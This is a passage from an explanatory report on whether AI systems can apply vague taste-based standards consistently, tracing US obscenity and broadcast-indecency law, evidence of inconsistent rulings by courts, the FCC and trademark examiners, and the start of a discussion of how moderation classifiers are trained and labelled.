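# Can AI systems apply vague, taste-based standards consistently and fairly?

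## What taste-based standards are and how American law defines obscenity and indecency

A taste-based standard is a norm that depends on whether something is offensive, indecent, tasteless or of artistic worth. Legislatures write such standards into criminal and broadcasting law when they forbid "obscene" or "patently offensive" material. Social media platforms and AI companies write them into content policies, with words such as "gratuitous". Someone has to decide whether a particular book, picture or request fits these words. For most of the history of these standards, judges, jurors, censors and editors made those decisions, but companies and public bodies now give part of this work to AI systems. American law on sexual material helps show what the work involves, because the courts have been revising their definitions for generations.

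One of the books they argued over is John Cleland's *Memoirs of a Woman of Pleasure*, a novel of about 1750 better known as *Fanny Hill*. It follows a country girl into prostitution and describes sex at length, without coarse words. In the 1960s the Massachusetts Attorney General brought a case against the novel under a law that let the state proceed against a book by name. Five academics, from Williams, Harvard, Boston University, MIT and Brandeis, defended its literary merit, its comedy or its historical value. A sixth witness, a private-school headmaster whose field was English literature, considered it hard-core pornography, patently offensive and without merit. The trial judge declared the book obscene and the state's highest court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* in 1966.

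It is unclear who is entitled to call any of the brothel scenes in that novel "patently offensive." The professors and the headmaster had expertise and the judges had authority, but neither group was obviously a fair sample of the readers whom the scenes might offend.

### Rules, standards and borderline cases

A rule is a norm whose conditions anyone can check without making a value judgement, such as a speed limit, which can be checked with a radar gun. A standard, such as an instruction to drive "at a reasonable speed", leaves a value judgement to whoever applies it. A legislature could try to govern novels by rule by banning every printed description of the genitals. Two clerks applying that ban would nearly always agree, but they would ban anatomy textbooks and allow a degrading scene that didn't describe the genitals. The standard "patently offensive" avoids both mistakes if the person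 applying it judges well, but another person judging just as carefully may reach the opposite conclusion.

Taste-based standards are hard to apply partly because they are vague. Twenty versions of one bedroom scene illustrate this. In version 1, a couple kiss and the chapter ends. In version 2 they undress, and in version 3 the narrator says in half a sentence that they slept together. Each later version adds one detail, such as a touch or a named body part, until version 20 runs to several pages of continuous anatomical description. Almost nobody finds version 1 offensive, and many readers would find version 20 patently offensive, yet nobody can identify the addition that made the difference. If no single addition ever makes a difference, version 20 must be as innocent as version 1, which those readers won't accept. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap,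 because the same puzzle arises when someone adds grains of sand one at a time and asks when they became a heap. A word is vague when it clearly applies at one end of such a series and clearly doesn't at the other, but no step between them marks where it begins to apply.

Items in that middle stretch are borderline cases, where competent, informed judges disagree about whether the standard applies. The disagreement does not come from missing facts. The professors and the headmaster had the same text of *Fanny Hill*, and more information about its contents would not have made them agree. Real books are also harder to judge than the twenty versions because they vary in tone, purpose, setting and literary quality as well as explicitness, so two readers may even rank the same five novels differently by offensiveness.

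What counts as obscene also changes over time. Judge Learned Hand accepted this in 1913, when he proposed that "obscene" should indicate the "present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame" that a community had reached.

People now give such items to two main kinds of AI system. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in a very large amount of writing. A reply in which it declines to do what a user asked is called a refusal. A classifier is a model that gives an item a score or a label, such as the probability that it is sexual. An operator who blocks everything above a certain score draws a sharp line through the twenty versions, but the operator chose where the line falls, since the meaning of "patently offensive" does not specify a score.

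### From *Hicklin* to *Memoirs*

In American law, obscenity is sexual material that fails a three-part test and so loses the First Amendment's protection for speech and the press. The test dates from 1973, and each part is a response to something in an earlier version.

The earliest leading test for obscenity came from an 1868 English case, *Regina v. Hicklin*. It allowed a court to condemn a book for the effect of an isolated passage on particularly susceptible people. Some American courts adopted *Hicklin*, and others came to reject it.

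The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Roth v. United States* (1957), sided with the courts that had rejected it. The justices upheld the convictions of a New York publisher who had mailed an obscene book and circulars and of a Los Angeles mail-order dealer. Justice William Brennan's opinion held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity because it is "utterly without redeeming social importance", but said that "sex and obscenity are not synonymous". A work was obscene only if its dominant theme, taken as a whole, appealed to prurient interest, as judged by "the average person, applying contemporary community standards". Community standards are what the average person in a given community accepts. *Roth* described prurient material as having a tendency to excite lustful thoughts, while a California statute of the following decade defined prurient interest more narrowly, as "a shameful or morbid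 interest in nudity, sex, or excretion".

*Roth* left open how bad the material had to be, and Justice Potter Stewart partly answered that question in the most famous sentence in this area of law. Nico Jacobellis managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, where he showed *Les Amants* ("The Lovers"), a French film about a bored wife who leaves her family for a young archaeologist. The state objected almost entirely to one love scene in the last reel, and the Ohio courts convicted Jacobellis and fined him a total of $2,500. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction without a majority opinion. Stewart wrote in a one-paragraph opinion that the Constitution limits criminal laws in this area to "hard-core pornography". He would not try to define that category further, and said "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so". But he wrote "I know it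 when I see it", and that the film in the case "is not that".

Stewart used the phrase to describe hard-core pornography, a narrower category than obscenity, and he did so while voting to protect a film. People often quote it as a definition of obscenity, or as a confession that judges ban whatever they dislike. Still, Stewart gave other people nothing they could apply. Chief Justice Earl Warren, in dissent, asked who could define hard-core pornography "with any greater clarity" than obscenity itself. Justice John Marshall Harlan, also dissenting, thought the outcome ultimately "depends on how particular challenged material happens to strike the minds of jurors" and of judges.

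Two years later, the Court reviewed a ban on *Fanny Hill* in *Memoirs*. Brennan's opinion said the state had to prove three things: that the dominant theme of the whole appealed to a prurient interest in sex; that the material was patently offensive because it affronted contemporary community standards; and that it was "utterly without redeeming social value". The Massachusetts court had conceded that the testimony might show "some minimal literary value" but had banned the book anyway, reasoning that a book need not be entirely worthless to be obscene. Brennan wrote that it must be, so a court could not weigh a book's merit against its prurience. Only two other justices joined his opinion, though others agreed for their own reasons that the ban could not stand.

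### The *Miller* test

The modern test comes from a much less literary case. A man named Miller had run a mass mailing to advertise illustrated "adult" books and a film. One envelope, with five unsolicited brochures in it, went to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager opened it together with his mother. They complained to the police, and a jury convicted Miller. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) sent the case back to the state court and, by five votes to four, laid down new guidelines. It was the first time since *Roth* that a majority of the justices had agreed on a definition. Material is obscene only if all of the following hold:

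- "the average person, applying contemporary community standards", would conclude that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest;
- the work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable state law specifically defines;
- the work as a whole lacks "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

It is convenient to call these the prurience part, the offensiveness part and the value part.

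The offensiveness part mixes rule and standard. The requirement that state law define the conduct works like a rule, since a legislature has to publish a list. Chief Justice Warren Burger gave examples of what the list could include, among them "ultimate sexual acts" and "lewd exhibition of the genitals". But each of his examples opens with the words "patently offensive representations or descriptions", and "lewd" is itself evaluative. The list narrows the subject matter, but jurors still have to judge which depictions of a listed act are offensive and which are merely explicit.

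The majority made it easier to convict under the value part of the test. Burger objected that *Memoirs* had required the prosecution to prove a negative, that a work had no redeeming value whatever, and called this burden "virtually impossible to discharge". Since 1973, a trace of merit has not been enough to protect a work, which must have serious value when taken as a whole. A publisher cannot rescue an obscene book by printing a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf, an example the justices took from a case of the year before.

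Burger treated prurient appeal and patent offensiveness as "essentially questions of fact", which jurors answer from what they know of their own community. Appeal courts can still review the constitutional question independently. In *Jacobellis* Brennan had argued that the relevant community was the whole nation. In *Miller* the Court rejected this view and let the jury apply the standards of California. The prosecution's expert on those standards was a police officer who had carried out a statewide survey. The question of which community should count has been disputed ever since.

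For the value part, the jury must ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work as a whole, while community standards govern the prurience and offensiveness parts. The U.S. Supreme Court made this distinction clear in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987). Police detectives in Rockford, Illinois, had bought magazines from attendants at two adult bookstores, and the trial judges told the juries to decide everything, including value, by the views of ordinary adults in Illinois. The Court held this instruction unconstitutional. Justice Byron White reasoned that ideas need no majority approval to be protected, and that a book's worth does not depend on its local popularity. A juror who believed himself bound by prevailing local opinion might never ask whether that opinion was reasonable. White added that a work can meet the standard even if only a minority of the population finds serious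 value in it.

Justice Antonin Scalia joined the opinion as the best reading of *Miller* but attacked the idea behind it. He pointed out that accomplished people have found literature in Dada and art in the replication of a soup can. He thought the law's "reasonable man" was of little use here and that courts would have to replace him with "the man of tolerably good taste", a description that shows the lack of any ascertainable standard. Scalia granted that fair and accurate decisions might sometimes be possible under such a test, but thought them impossible "in the cases that matter", which are the borderline ones. Justice Harry Blackmun was more hopeful about the same test. He read it to mean that if reasonable people differ about a work's merit, the view of the minority among them may be enough to protect it. On that reading, disagreement among competent critics counts in the author's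 favour, so a court can deal with a borderline case without resolving the disagreement.

### Indecency on the air

Radio and television must also meet a second, wider standard. A federal statute forbids "any obscene, indecent, or profane language" in broadcasting, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces it. The FCC defines indecent speech as material that, in context, portrays or describes sexual or excretory organs or activities in terms that are "patently offensive as measured by contemporary community standards for the broadcast medium".

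The leading case concerns "Filthy Words", a twelve-minute monologue in which the comedian George Carlin lists words that could never be said on the public airwaves and repeats them in a range of expressions. A New York station belonging to the Pacifica Foundation played it at about two in the afternoon on 30 October 1973, after warning listeners. A man who heard it while driving with his young son complained, and the FCC ruled the broadcast indecent. It imposed no penalty but placed the ruling in the station's licence file. Pacifica did not dispute that the broadcast was patently offensive, but argued that it could not be indecent because swearing for comic effect has no prurient appeal.

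In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to four, the argument that indecent material must have prurient appeal. The Court reasoned that the statute lists "obscene", "indecent" and "profane" as alternatives, so each word has its own meaning, and only "obscene" requires prurient appeal. "Indecent" normally refers to "nonconformance with accepted standards of morality". The Court allowed the restriction because broadcasting reaches into the home, where a listener cannot wholly avoid offensive material, and because children can easily tune in. The FCC had compared the restriction to nuisance law, which channels conduct to a suitable time and place more than it prohibits it.

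The FCC acknowledges that the First Amendment protects indecent material, but its rules keep it off the air between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., when children are most likely to be in the audience. Obscene material may not be broadcast at any hour.

Unlike the *Miller* test, the indecency definition has no prurience requirement and no separate test of a work's value. Merit can be considered only under the words "in context", and whoever is judging must again decide how much it should count.

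### Notice and arbitrary enforcement

American courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" when its wording is so unclear that it denies people due process. The doctrine rests partly on lack of notice, since people cannot avoid what a law forbids if they cannot tell in advance what that is. It also rests on the risk of arbitrary enforcement, since a vague text does little to limit whom police, prosecutors and juries can punish.

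Defendants have raised both against obscenity law from the start. In *Roth* they objected that words such as "obscene" and "filthy" do not mean the same thing to all people at all times. Brennan admitted that the words were imprecise but denied that this was enough to invalidate the law. Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that the Constitution "does not require impossible standards". The language of a statute is sufficient if it gives a fairly definite warning, by common understanding, and if judges and juries can administer it fairly. Marginal cases do not make a criminal law void. In terms of the twenty versions, a statute can survive even if nobody can say where version 9 falls, as long as people know where versions 1 and 20 fall.

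Burger made the same argument in *Miller*. He reasoned that a dealer has fair notice if he sells material showing "hard core" conduct of a kind that state law specifically defines, and that no legislature can be expected to write with "god-like precision". Justice William Douglas answered in dissent that California might now send a man to prison under standards that had not been part of any law until the day of the decision. Brennan, who had written *Roth* and *Memoirs*, had by then come to believe that obscenity "cannot be defined with sufficient specificity and clarity to provide fair notice", and he repeated this view in his *Pope* dissent fourteen years later.

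Consistency at least partly addresses the complaint about arbitrariness, but it addresses the complaint about notice only if the people subject to the decisions can also predict them. A censor who always applied the same unspoken standard would treat every author alike, but no author could know beforehand what it prohibited.

### Governments and private companies

The First Amendment restricts the federal government, and the Fourteenth extends its limits to the states. A private company that runs a social network or sells access to a language model may therefore forbid sexual material that is nowhere near obscene, in whatever words it chooses. A user whose request the model refuses has no First Amendment claim against the company and cannot have its content policy struck down as void for vagueness. The user can still reasonably criticize the policy for giving too little notice or allowing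 arbitrary decisions, but these are arguments about good practice, not constitutional law. The First Amendment still applies when a public body relies on a model, as when a state school removes a novel because a model has labelled it indecent.

### The test applied to *Fanny Hill*

If a prosecutor today charged a bookseller with obscenity for selling *Fanny Hill* and read one of the brothel scenes aloud, the jury could not convict on that scene alone, as it could have under *Hicklin*. *Miller* requires jurors to consider the whole novel when they judge its prurient appeal and value.

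A jury could decide either way on whether the book appeals to prurient interest. Jurors would ask how the average adult in their community would respond to it, leaving aside the most easily shocked and the most jaded. The book contains sex throughout, and the Massachusetts courts readily found prurient appeal. The professors thought readers responded to it as literature, partly because the ornate language creates distance from the acts.

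To prove offensiveness, the prosecutor would first have to show that the scene describes conduct on the state's list. This takes little judgment, because the list will include sexual intercourse. The prosecutor would also have to show that the description is patently offensive by contemporary standards, which takes more judgment. A finding from the 1960s wouldn't settle that question, and a community used to far franker prose and film may well not be offended by an eighteenth-century novel with no coarse words in it.

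The change from *Memoirs* to *Miller* matters for the value part of the test, because "some minimal literary value" was enough to save the book in 1966 and would not be enough now. The defence would have to show that a reasonable person would find serious value in the book, and it would call witnesses like the five academics, who placed Cleland beside Fielding and Richardson in the history of the English novel. A witness like the headmaster could contradict them, but under *Pope* the academics' view need not be the majority's. The defence would very probably win on value, and one failed part is enough to acquit. UMKC School of Law's *Regulation of Obscenity* lists James Joyce's *Ulysses* and D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover* among the early American battles over novels, and notes that the courts have since turned almost entirely to images.

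If a radio station broadcast a reading of the same scene at two in the afternoon, the FCC could rule the broadcast indecent if it found the passage patently offensive for the broadcast medium, in context, at an hour when children might be listening. It would not have to find prurient appeal or a lack of serious value, so the professors would be much less help. The FCC could rule this way even if any shop in the country may sell the book.

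## How consistently courts, regulators and jurors have applied them

Between *Memoirs* in 1966 and *Miller* in 1973, no definition of obscenity had majority support on the U.S. Supreme Court, but the justices still had to decide whether particular paperbacks, magazines and films were obscene.

### *Redrup* and the reversals without opinions

In *Redrup v. New York* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court heard three obscenity cases together. A New York court had convicted a newsstand clerk for selling two paperbacks to a plainclothes patrolman, a Kentucky bookseller was also appealing, and an Arkansas prosecutor wanted eight magazines destroyed. The Court's unsigned opinion listed the different tests its members used. Two justices thought a state could never punish a writing or picture for obscenity, and a third would have allowed it only for a narrow, clearly identifiable class of material. Others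 applied the three requirements from *Memoirs*. The Court reversed all three judgments because they could not stand under any of these views.

Harlan and Justice Tom Clark dissented. The Court had taken the cases to settle other legal questions, assuming that the material was obscene. Harlan objected that it was now deciding them on the one issue it had deliberately excluded.

After *Redrup*, whenever at least five justices, each using a personal test, thought an item was not obscene, the Court reversed the judgment without explaining why. Brennan counted 31 cases decided this way by 1973. The Court issued two of these orders on 12 June 1967, in *Keney v. New York* and *Cobert v. New York*. Each consists of one sentence and a citation of *Redrup*. In *Keney* only Harlan would have upheld the judgment. In *Cobert* Warren, Clark, Brennan and Harlan would all have upheld it, so a single vote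 decided the case. Neither order describes the material, so a bookseller who read both could not have learned why the justices were more closely divided in *Cobert*.

These 31 cases are hard to turn into a rate of disagreement. The Court ruled for the sellers of the material in all of them, and it also refused, again without giving reasons, to hear many other appeals, which left the lower courts' findings in place.

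### Brennan's change of mind

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, about two films at an Atlanta cinema, on the same day it announced the *Miller* test. The cinema had posted signs at the door barring anyone under 21 and asking people offended by the nude body not to enter. The majority let Georgia treat obscene films as unprotected even when only consenting adults saw them. Brennan, who had written *Roth* sixteen years earlier, dissented and abandoned the approach he had started there. Stewart and Justice Thurgood Marshall joined him.

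Brennan rejected the idea that the confusion after *Roth* came from the justices' failure to settle on a single test, and that the new *Miller* majority might therefore end it. He argued that any definition has to use terms such as "prurient interest", "patent offensiveness" and "serious literary value", whose meaning varies with the "experience, outlook, and even idiosyncrasies" of the person applying them. Whether an item is obscene may also depend on how the seller presents it and to whom, so judges have to proceed case by case whatever the wording. He had conceded in *Roth* that some cases would be marginal, but by 1973 he thought that "almost every case is 'marginal.'"

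Brennan considered a plain rule that would leave every depiction or description of human sexual organs unprotected. He granted that it would produce consistent decisions, but he called it "appallingly overbroad" and thought no narrower wording would reduce the vagueness enough.

Justice Brennan thought the vagueness of obscenity law denied sellers fair notice and discouraged lawful speech. He thought it also strained the courts, because even the most careful state judge could not be certain that something was obscene until five justices had agreed. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* summarizes his conclusion that government should regulate sexual material only to protect children, and adults who have not consented to see it.

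Brennan's remark about marginal cases described those that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, so it is limited evidence about books and films in general. Prosecutors rarely charge plainly innocent works, and defendants with hopeless cases have less reason to appeal, so borderline works were far more common on the Court's docket than in an ordinary bookshop. Even so, borderline cases are the ones for which people need a standard.

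### The FCC on *Saving Private Ryan* and *The Blues*

The FCC's rulings can be compared more closely than the Court's, because a single agency applied one published test to the same few words within about two years. A 2001 policy statement listed three factors for deciding whether material is patently offensive: how explicit or graphic it is, whether it dwells on or repeats the sexual or excretory matter, and whether it panders, titillates or aims to shock. Until 2004 the FCC did not treat a single passing expletive as indecent. It changed its position after the singer Bono swore while accepting a Golden Globe on live television. By 2006 it presumed that any use of "fuck" or "shit" was indecent, with exceptions for words essential to an artistic or educational work and for some news interviews.

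On Veterans Day 2004, ABC broadcast *Saving Private Ryan*, a Second World War film whose soldiers swear repeatedly. According to TVWeek's *FCC Rejects 'Saving Private Ryan' Complaints* (2005), 66 ABC affiliates, which reached 36 per cent of American television households, refused to carry it because they feared a penalty. Three months later the FCC unanimously rejected the complaints, so the stations had guessed wrong despite having lawyers and a strong financial interest in guessing correctly. The FCC explained in a news release, *Commission Denies Indecency Complaints Against Veterans Day Broadcast of "Saving Private Ryan"* (2005), that the language was generally part of the soldiers' dialogue and was not indecent "in light of the overall context".

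In 2006 the FCC ruled against *The Blues: Godfathers and Sons*, a documentary in which musicians swear in interviews, from a series by Martin Scorsese. It reasoned that the film could have served its educational purpose without the repeated expletives. Commissioner Jonathan Adelstein disagreed, in a statement that TV Technology's *Dirty Words Cost* reproduced. He argued that coarse language was part of the culture of the people in the film, and that cutting it would keep the filmmaker from conveying the reality of his subject. He said the FCC had used this same reasoning about *Saving Private Ryan*.

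A regulator can reach different verdicts on the same word and still be consistent, because a standard that depends on context is meant to distinguish a soldier's curse from a disc jockey's. But the distinction has to rest on some feature that a broadcaster can look for in the next programme, and in *Fox Television Stations, Inc. v. FCC* (2010) a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, could not find one. Judge Rosemary Pooler asked how expletives could be more essential to the realism of a fictional film than to interviews with real people about their lives. She noted that the FCC had counted parental warnings in favour of *Saving Private Ryan* but considered them irrelevant to a rape scene in another film, and she saw "little rhyme or reason" in the decisions. The court found no sign that the FCC was deliberately suppressing viewpoints, but Pooler thought it hard not to speculate that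 the commissioners were more comfortable with a mainstream war film than with a documentary about "an outsider genre of musical experience".

According to the same opinion, the FCC found "bullshit" patently offensive in an episode of the police drama *NYPD Blue* because it was "vulgar, graphic and explicit", but cleared "dickhead" because it was not sufficiently so. In both cases, the FCC repeated the words of the test without applying them. When a judge asked at the hearing whether a programme warning teenagers about premarital sex would be allowed, the FCC's lawyer could say only, "I suspect it would."

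The FCC's rulings on CBS's *The Early Show* are the clearest case of inconsistency, because the agency reached opposite verdicts on the same broadcast. A guest had called a contestant on a reality show a "bullshitter". The FCC first found the remark "shocking and gratuitous", partly because it was made in a morning television interview. After the networks appealed, the FCC asked for the case back, took public comments and reversed itself because the remark came in a "bona fide news interview". The interview setting therefore counted against the broadcaster in the first ruling and excused it in the second, although the reversal could also be called a success for the review process, since the agency corrected itself.

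### What the courts decided in the *Fox* litigation

The Second Circuit struck down the FCC's indecency policy as unconstitutionally vague, though it said the agency might be able to write a valid one. It contrasted the policy with the FCC's approach in the first nine years after *Pacifica*, when only the seven words in Carlin's monologue were grounds for enforcement. Some offensive broadcasts got through, but broadcasters knew which words were covered, and the FCC brought no enforcement actions in those years.

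The case then reached the U.S. Supreme Court for a second time. In 2009, the Court had upheld the FCC's change of policy under administrative law without deciding whether it was constitutional. *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012) ended the case on a narrow ground. The FCC could not hold the broadcasts against the broadcasters because it had not warned them beforehand that a passing expletive or a moment of nudity could be indecent. The Court set aside the Second Circuit's judgment and left open whether the policy violated the First Amendment. In *ABC, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the Second Circuit then cancelled a penalty against 44 ABC stations for nudity in *NYPD Blue*. The Supreme Court thus neither adopted nor rejected the careful criticism of the FCC's reasoning that three Second Circuit judges made in 2010.

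### Whether jurors can apply a community's standard

Jurors usually decide only one case, so they cannot build up experience of similar ones as commissioners and judges do. In an obscenity trial they must apply the standard of the average person in their community instead of their own, and courts have disagreed about what that standard means. FindLaw's *Some Unanswered Questions About the Application of the Contemporary Community Standard* describes two state courts that read the same passages from U.S. Supreme Court opinions and drew opposite conclusions. In 1983 a Texas court held that a community may tolerate material without finding it acceptable, and refused to define the standard by tolerance. In 1985 a Colorado court attached "critical importance" to the justices' repeated use of the word "tolerance", and held that the First Amendment requires a tolerance standard. A juror who disliked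 a film but thought other adults should be free to watch it might vote to convict under the Texas reading and to acquit under the Colorado one.

*A Universal Standard for Obscenity* (2016), by the political scientist Michael Fix, reports a survey experiment on the gap between people's own standards and the ones they apply to others. About 399 students in introductory politics courses at Georgia State University took part for extra credit. Each first rated how appropriate it would be "for you personally" to view six kinds of photographs or video, from a nude woman to violent or sadomasochistic sex, on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate). Fix then randomly assigned the students to rate the same six items either for adults in the general population or for viewing in a relevant educational context.

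Fix defined a consensus as at least 75 per cent of respondents falling on the same side of the scale. For personal viewing, respondents reached a consensus on two items, judging both sex between two men and sadomasochistic or violent material inappropriate. For adults in general, no item reached even 55 per cent in either direction. If a community divides 55 to 45, two members picked at random will disagree about half the time.

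The students' ratings for other adults had a correlation of 0.75 with their ratings for themselves (where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). For the educational context the correlation was 0.56. Fix concludes that jurors will have trouble setting their own views aside, which agrees with earlier work by Joseph Scott and colleagues. But on average the students rated every item as more appropriate for adults in general than for themselves. The mean rating for sex between two men, for example, was 2.36 for themselves and 3.41 for adults in general.

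Another limitation is that Fix asked students what they thought was appropriate for other adults, whereas a juror has to estimate what the community accepts. A student could have strict opinions about what others should watch and still know that most of Atlanta is more relaxed. A test of the juror's task would ask people to predict their neighbours' answers and compare the predictions with a survey of those neighbours. The sample was also young, and almost 40 per cent of the students said they were somewhat or very likely to be less than truthful when a question made them uncomfortable. Fix argues that students at one university should be more alike than people in most legal communities, so a broader sample would probably show even less consensus.

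Fix's students rated written descriptions, whereas jurors see the films, and this difference may matter a good deal. *Estimating Community Standards* (1991), by Daniel Linz, Edward Donnerstein and colleagues, studied community standards for an obscenity prosecution. Fix cites it as evidence that viewing the material can change how much of it people will tolerate. An ordinary opinion poll offered in court as proof of the local standard may therefore measure reactions to a phrase such as "hard-core film" rather than to the film on trial. The surveys are also hard to combine because researchers have asked different questions. Some asked whether material was offensive, others whether the community tolerated it, and one whether each picture was "pornographic".

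Perfect knowledge of everyone's opinions might not solve the problem either. Alan Miller, in *The Problem of Obscenity* (2024), uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual views into a group decision. He assumes that a community's standard depends only on its members' standards, and that no person's or community's standard condemns every possible work. He then requires that if all members share a standard, the community adopts it, and that if all members become more permissive, the community does too. The method of combining standards must also treat all people alike and all works alike in advance. He proves that the only method that meets these conditions is to call a work obscene only if every member does.

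Majority voting can fail by condemning every work even when nobody wants to ban everything. Suppose three people judge three works, and each would permit a different work and condemn the other two. Every work then has two votes against it, so the majority condemns all three. With twelve people, twelve works and the same pattern, even a requirement of eleven votes out of twelve condemns everything.

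A court could not use the unanimity method, since a single tolerant resident would make conviction impossible. Alan Miller infers that the community standards courts have in mind do not exist. A defender of the law can reject one of his assumptions, such as the link between community and individual standards, which Miller concedes he cannot prove. The defender could argue that a community has shared norms that are more than a sum of individual opinions, but would then have to explain how twelve jurors are supposed to find them.

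### Trademarks the government called scandalous

Trademark examiners have left a much larger record than juries. From 1946 a federal statute barred the registration of "immoral" or "scandalous" marks, and the Patent and Trademark Office (PTO) asked whether a "substantial composite of the general public" would find a mark shocking or offensive. Civil servants were applying a taste-based standard to short pieces of text, and the standard specified whose taste counted. In 2019 Beebe and Fromer, two law professors at New York University, studied how examiners had applied it. They downloaded some 3.1 million letters that the PTO had sent to applicants and searched them by keyword for the grounds of refusal. Between 2003 and 2015, people filed 3.6 million applications for marks containing text, and the PTO refused 1,901 of them as immoral or scandalous. Applicants overcame 140 of these refusals,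 and the PTO eventually registered 91 of those marks.

The study's best evidence is a set of 114 applications that the PTO refused both as scandalous and as confusingly similar to another mark for similar goods. In each case, the PTO had already accepted, or was about to accept, a near-match to the mark it called too scandalous to register. It refused CAMEL TOES for clothing as scandalous and as too close to the registered mark CAMEL TOES, also for clothing. In June 2013 it refused P.H.U.C. CANCER (PLEASE HELP US CURE CANCER) for clothing on both grounds, and four days later it registered PHUC for clothing.

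Applicants' explanations also had uneven success. One applicant told the PTO that F'D UP stood for "fired up" and got the mark registered. Another argued that EFFU need not be vulgar, but the examiner rejected the argument. Beebe and Fromer also cite an earlier count by Anne Gilson LaLonde and Jerome Gilson of 41 applications containing the slang term MILF, of which 20 had received a refusal for scandalousness and 20 had not.

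These figures show dozens of contradictions, but they do not give the probability that two examiners would disagree about the same mark. The 114 double refusals are 6 per cent of all refusals for scandalousness. That share leaves out contradictions where no similar mark was already registered, and it may include pairs that an examiner could reasonably tell apart, such as FAT COCK BEER and the registered RED COCK BEER, which is easier to read as the name of a bird. The study also grew out of a brief that the researchers had filed in a case about whether the statute was constitutional. The inconsistency was concentrated in a very small part of the examiners' work, since they refused only about one application in 1,900 as scandalous and the great majority of marks presumably raised no question of taste.

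The case, *Iancu v. Brunetti*, concerned a clothing brand called FUCT. The PTO refused the mark even though its owner suggested that the name could stand for "Friends U Can't Trust", an explanation much like the one that had worked for F'D UP. A federal appeals court ruled for the owner in 2017 and said it could not "discern any pattern" in when an offensive term would block registration. *Scandalous or Immoral, Disparaging or Deceptive Marks*, a guide from Aaron Hall's law firm, reports that the U.S. Supreme Court held the ban unconstitutional in 2019. The majority based its decision on the ban's discrimination between viewpoints, not on how erratically examiners had applied it.

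### Gewirtz's defence of intuition

Some lawyers think critics of this record expect the wrong thing from judges. Paul Gewirtz, a Yale Law School professor, defended Stewart's famous sentence in his 1996 essay *On "I Know It When I See It"*. He valued the sentence's candour and argued that intuition and emotion have a legitimate place in judging alongside reasoned explanation.

The FCC's rulings support him up to a point. The agency had a definition, three factors and a growing body of precedents, yet it still explained its decisions by calling one word "vulgar, graphic and explicit" and another not sufficiently so. These explanations probably told broadcasters no more than Stewart's sentence would have, and they were less honest about how the agency had decided. Brennan's failure to find a workable definition in sixteen years also suggests that some reliance on intuition is unavoidable.

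Gewirtz's defence is much weaker for an institution than for a single judge. Stewart's intuitions may have been steady, but a bookseller in 1967 had to predict the combined reactions of nine justices, and a trademark applicant had to predict the reaction of whichever examiner got the file. People who judge by intuition are also most likely to mistake the unfamiliar for the offensive, as Pooler suspected had happened with *The Blues*, and a filmmaker cannot easily rebut a reaction that comes without reasons. Stewart himself seems to have lost confidence in the approach, since he joined a 1973 dissent that quoted his sentence and described the justices as "manifestly unable" to describe obscenity in advance.

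### A fair comparison for machines

If a language model allowed a brothel scene from *Fanny Hill* on Monday and refused it on Tuesday, it would be inconsistent, but the FCC was also inconsistent about *The Early Show*. A fairer test than perfect consistency is whether the system does better or worse than competent people given the same items and the same written standard. The court cases and trademark files don't show how well people would do on that test, because nobody gave the same set of items to several judges or examiners working independently.

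The comparison should also separate clear cases from borderline ones. People divide almost evenly over some sexual material, so a system that judges it inconsistently may be no worse than a jury. Inconsistent judgments of an anatomy textbook can't be excused this way, because there is no record of people dividing similarly over such books.

A high consistency score would not be enough to make a system a good judge either, since the rule Brennan rejected would also have scored well. Courts and agencies also had ways to correct their decisions. The newsstand clerk in *Redrup* could appeal, CBS got the FCC to reconsider, and Brunetti had the statute struck down. If a company replaces an erratic examiner with an equally erratic model and gives users no way to challenge the result, the process becomes less fair even though the rate of disagreement is the same.

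## How a written standard becomes an AI system's decision

A juror in an obscenity trial hears the test, looks at the material and votes. When a company uses AI to apply its standards, the decision depends on several stages, and different people shape each stage, often months before a user makes a request. Companies combine the stages in different ways, and few use all of them for every decision.

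Two invented borderline cases help show where vagueness enters the decision. In the first, a novelist asks a chatbot to write a brothel scene in the style of *Fanny Hill*, frank about the sex but without coarse words. In the second, an art student posts a photograph of a life-drawing class to a social network. The nude model reclines on a sofa and smiles at the camera.

### Filtering and labelling the training data

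Before training a language model, developers usually filter the web pages, books and other text they have collected, removing what a word list or classifier marks as unsuitable. Meta lists this filtering, along with safety-focused training, among the protections on its Muse Spark model.

At this stage nobody has made a request, so the filter cannot take anyone's purpose into account. It may also lack context. If it scores a long book one passage at a time, it could drop the brothel chapters of *Fanny Hill* and keep the rest. That would repeat the mistake of *Hicklin*, which allowed a work to be judged by isolated passages. The model would then be trained on fewer literary passages about sex, so it may write the novelist's scene badly or confuse it with pornography, even if the company's policy allows the scene.

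Classifiers and later stages of training also need labelled examples, which people or other models create by recording whether the standard applies to each item. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that makes its posts and moderation labels public. Two of the researchers began with a trial on 100 posts, discussed their disagreements and wrote a codebook with decision rules for difficult cases such as artistic nudity. They then labelled the full set independently, and a third researcher settled the disagreements that discussion had not resolved.

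The two labellers disagreed on 163 of the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, but on none of the 1,000 posts from established organizations such as universities and news outlets. Most disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance and threats. Their overall agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

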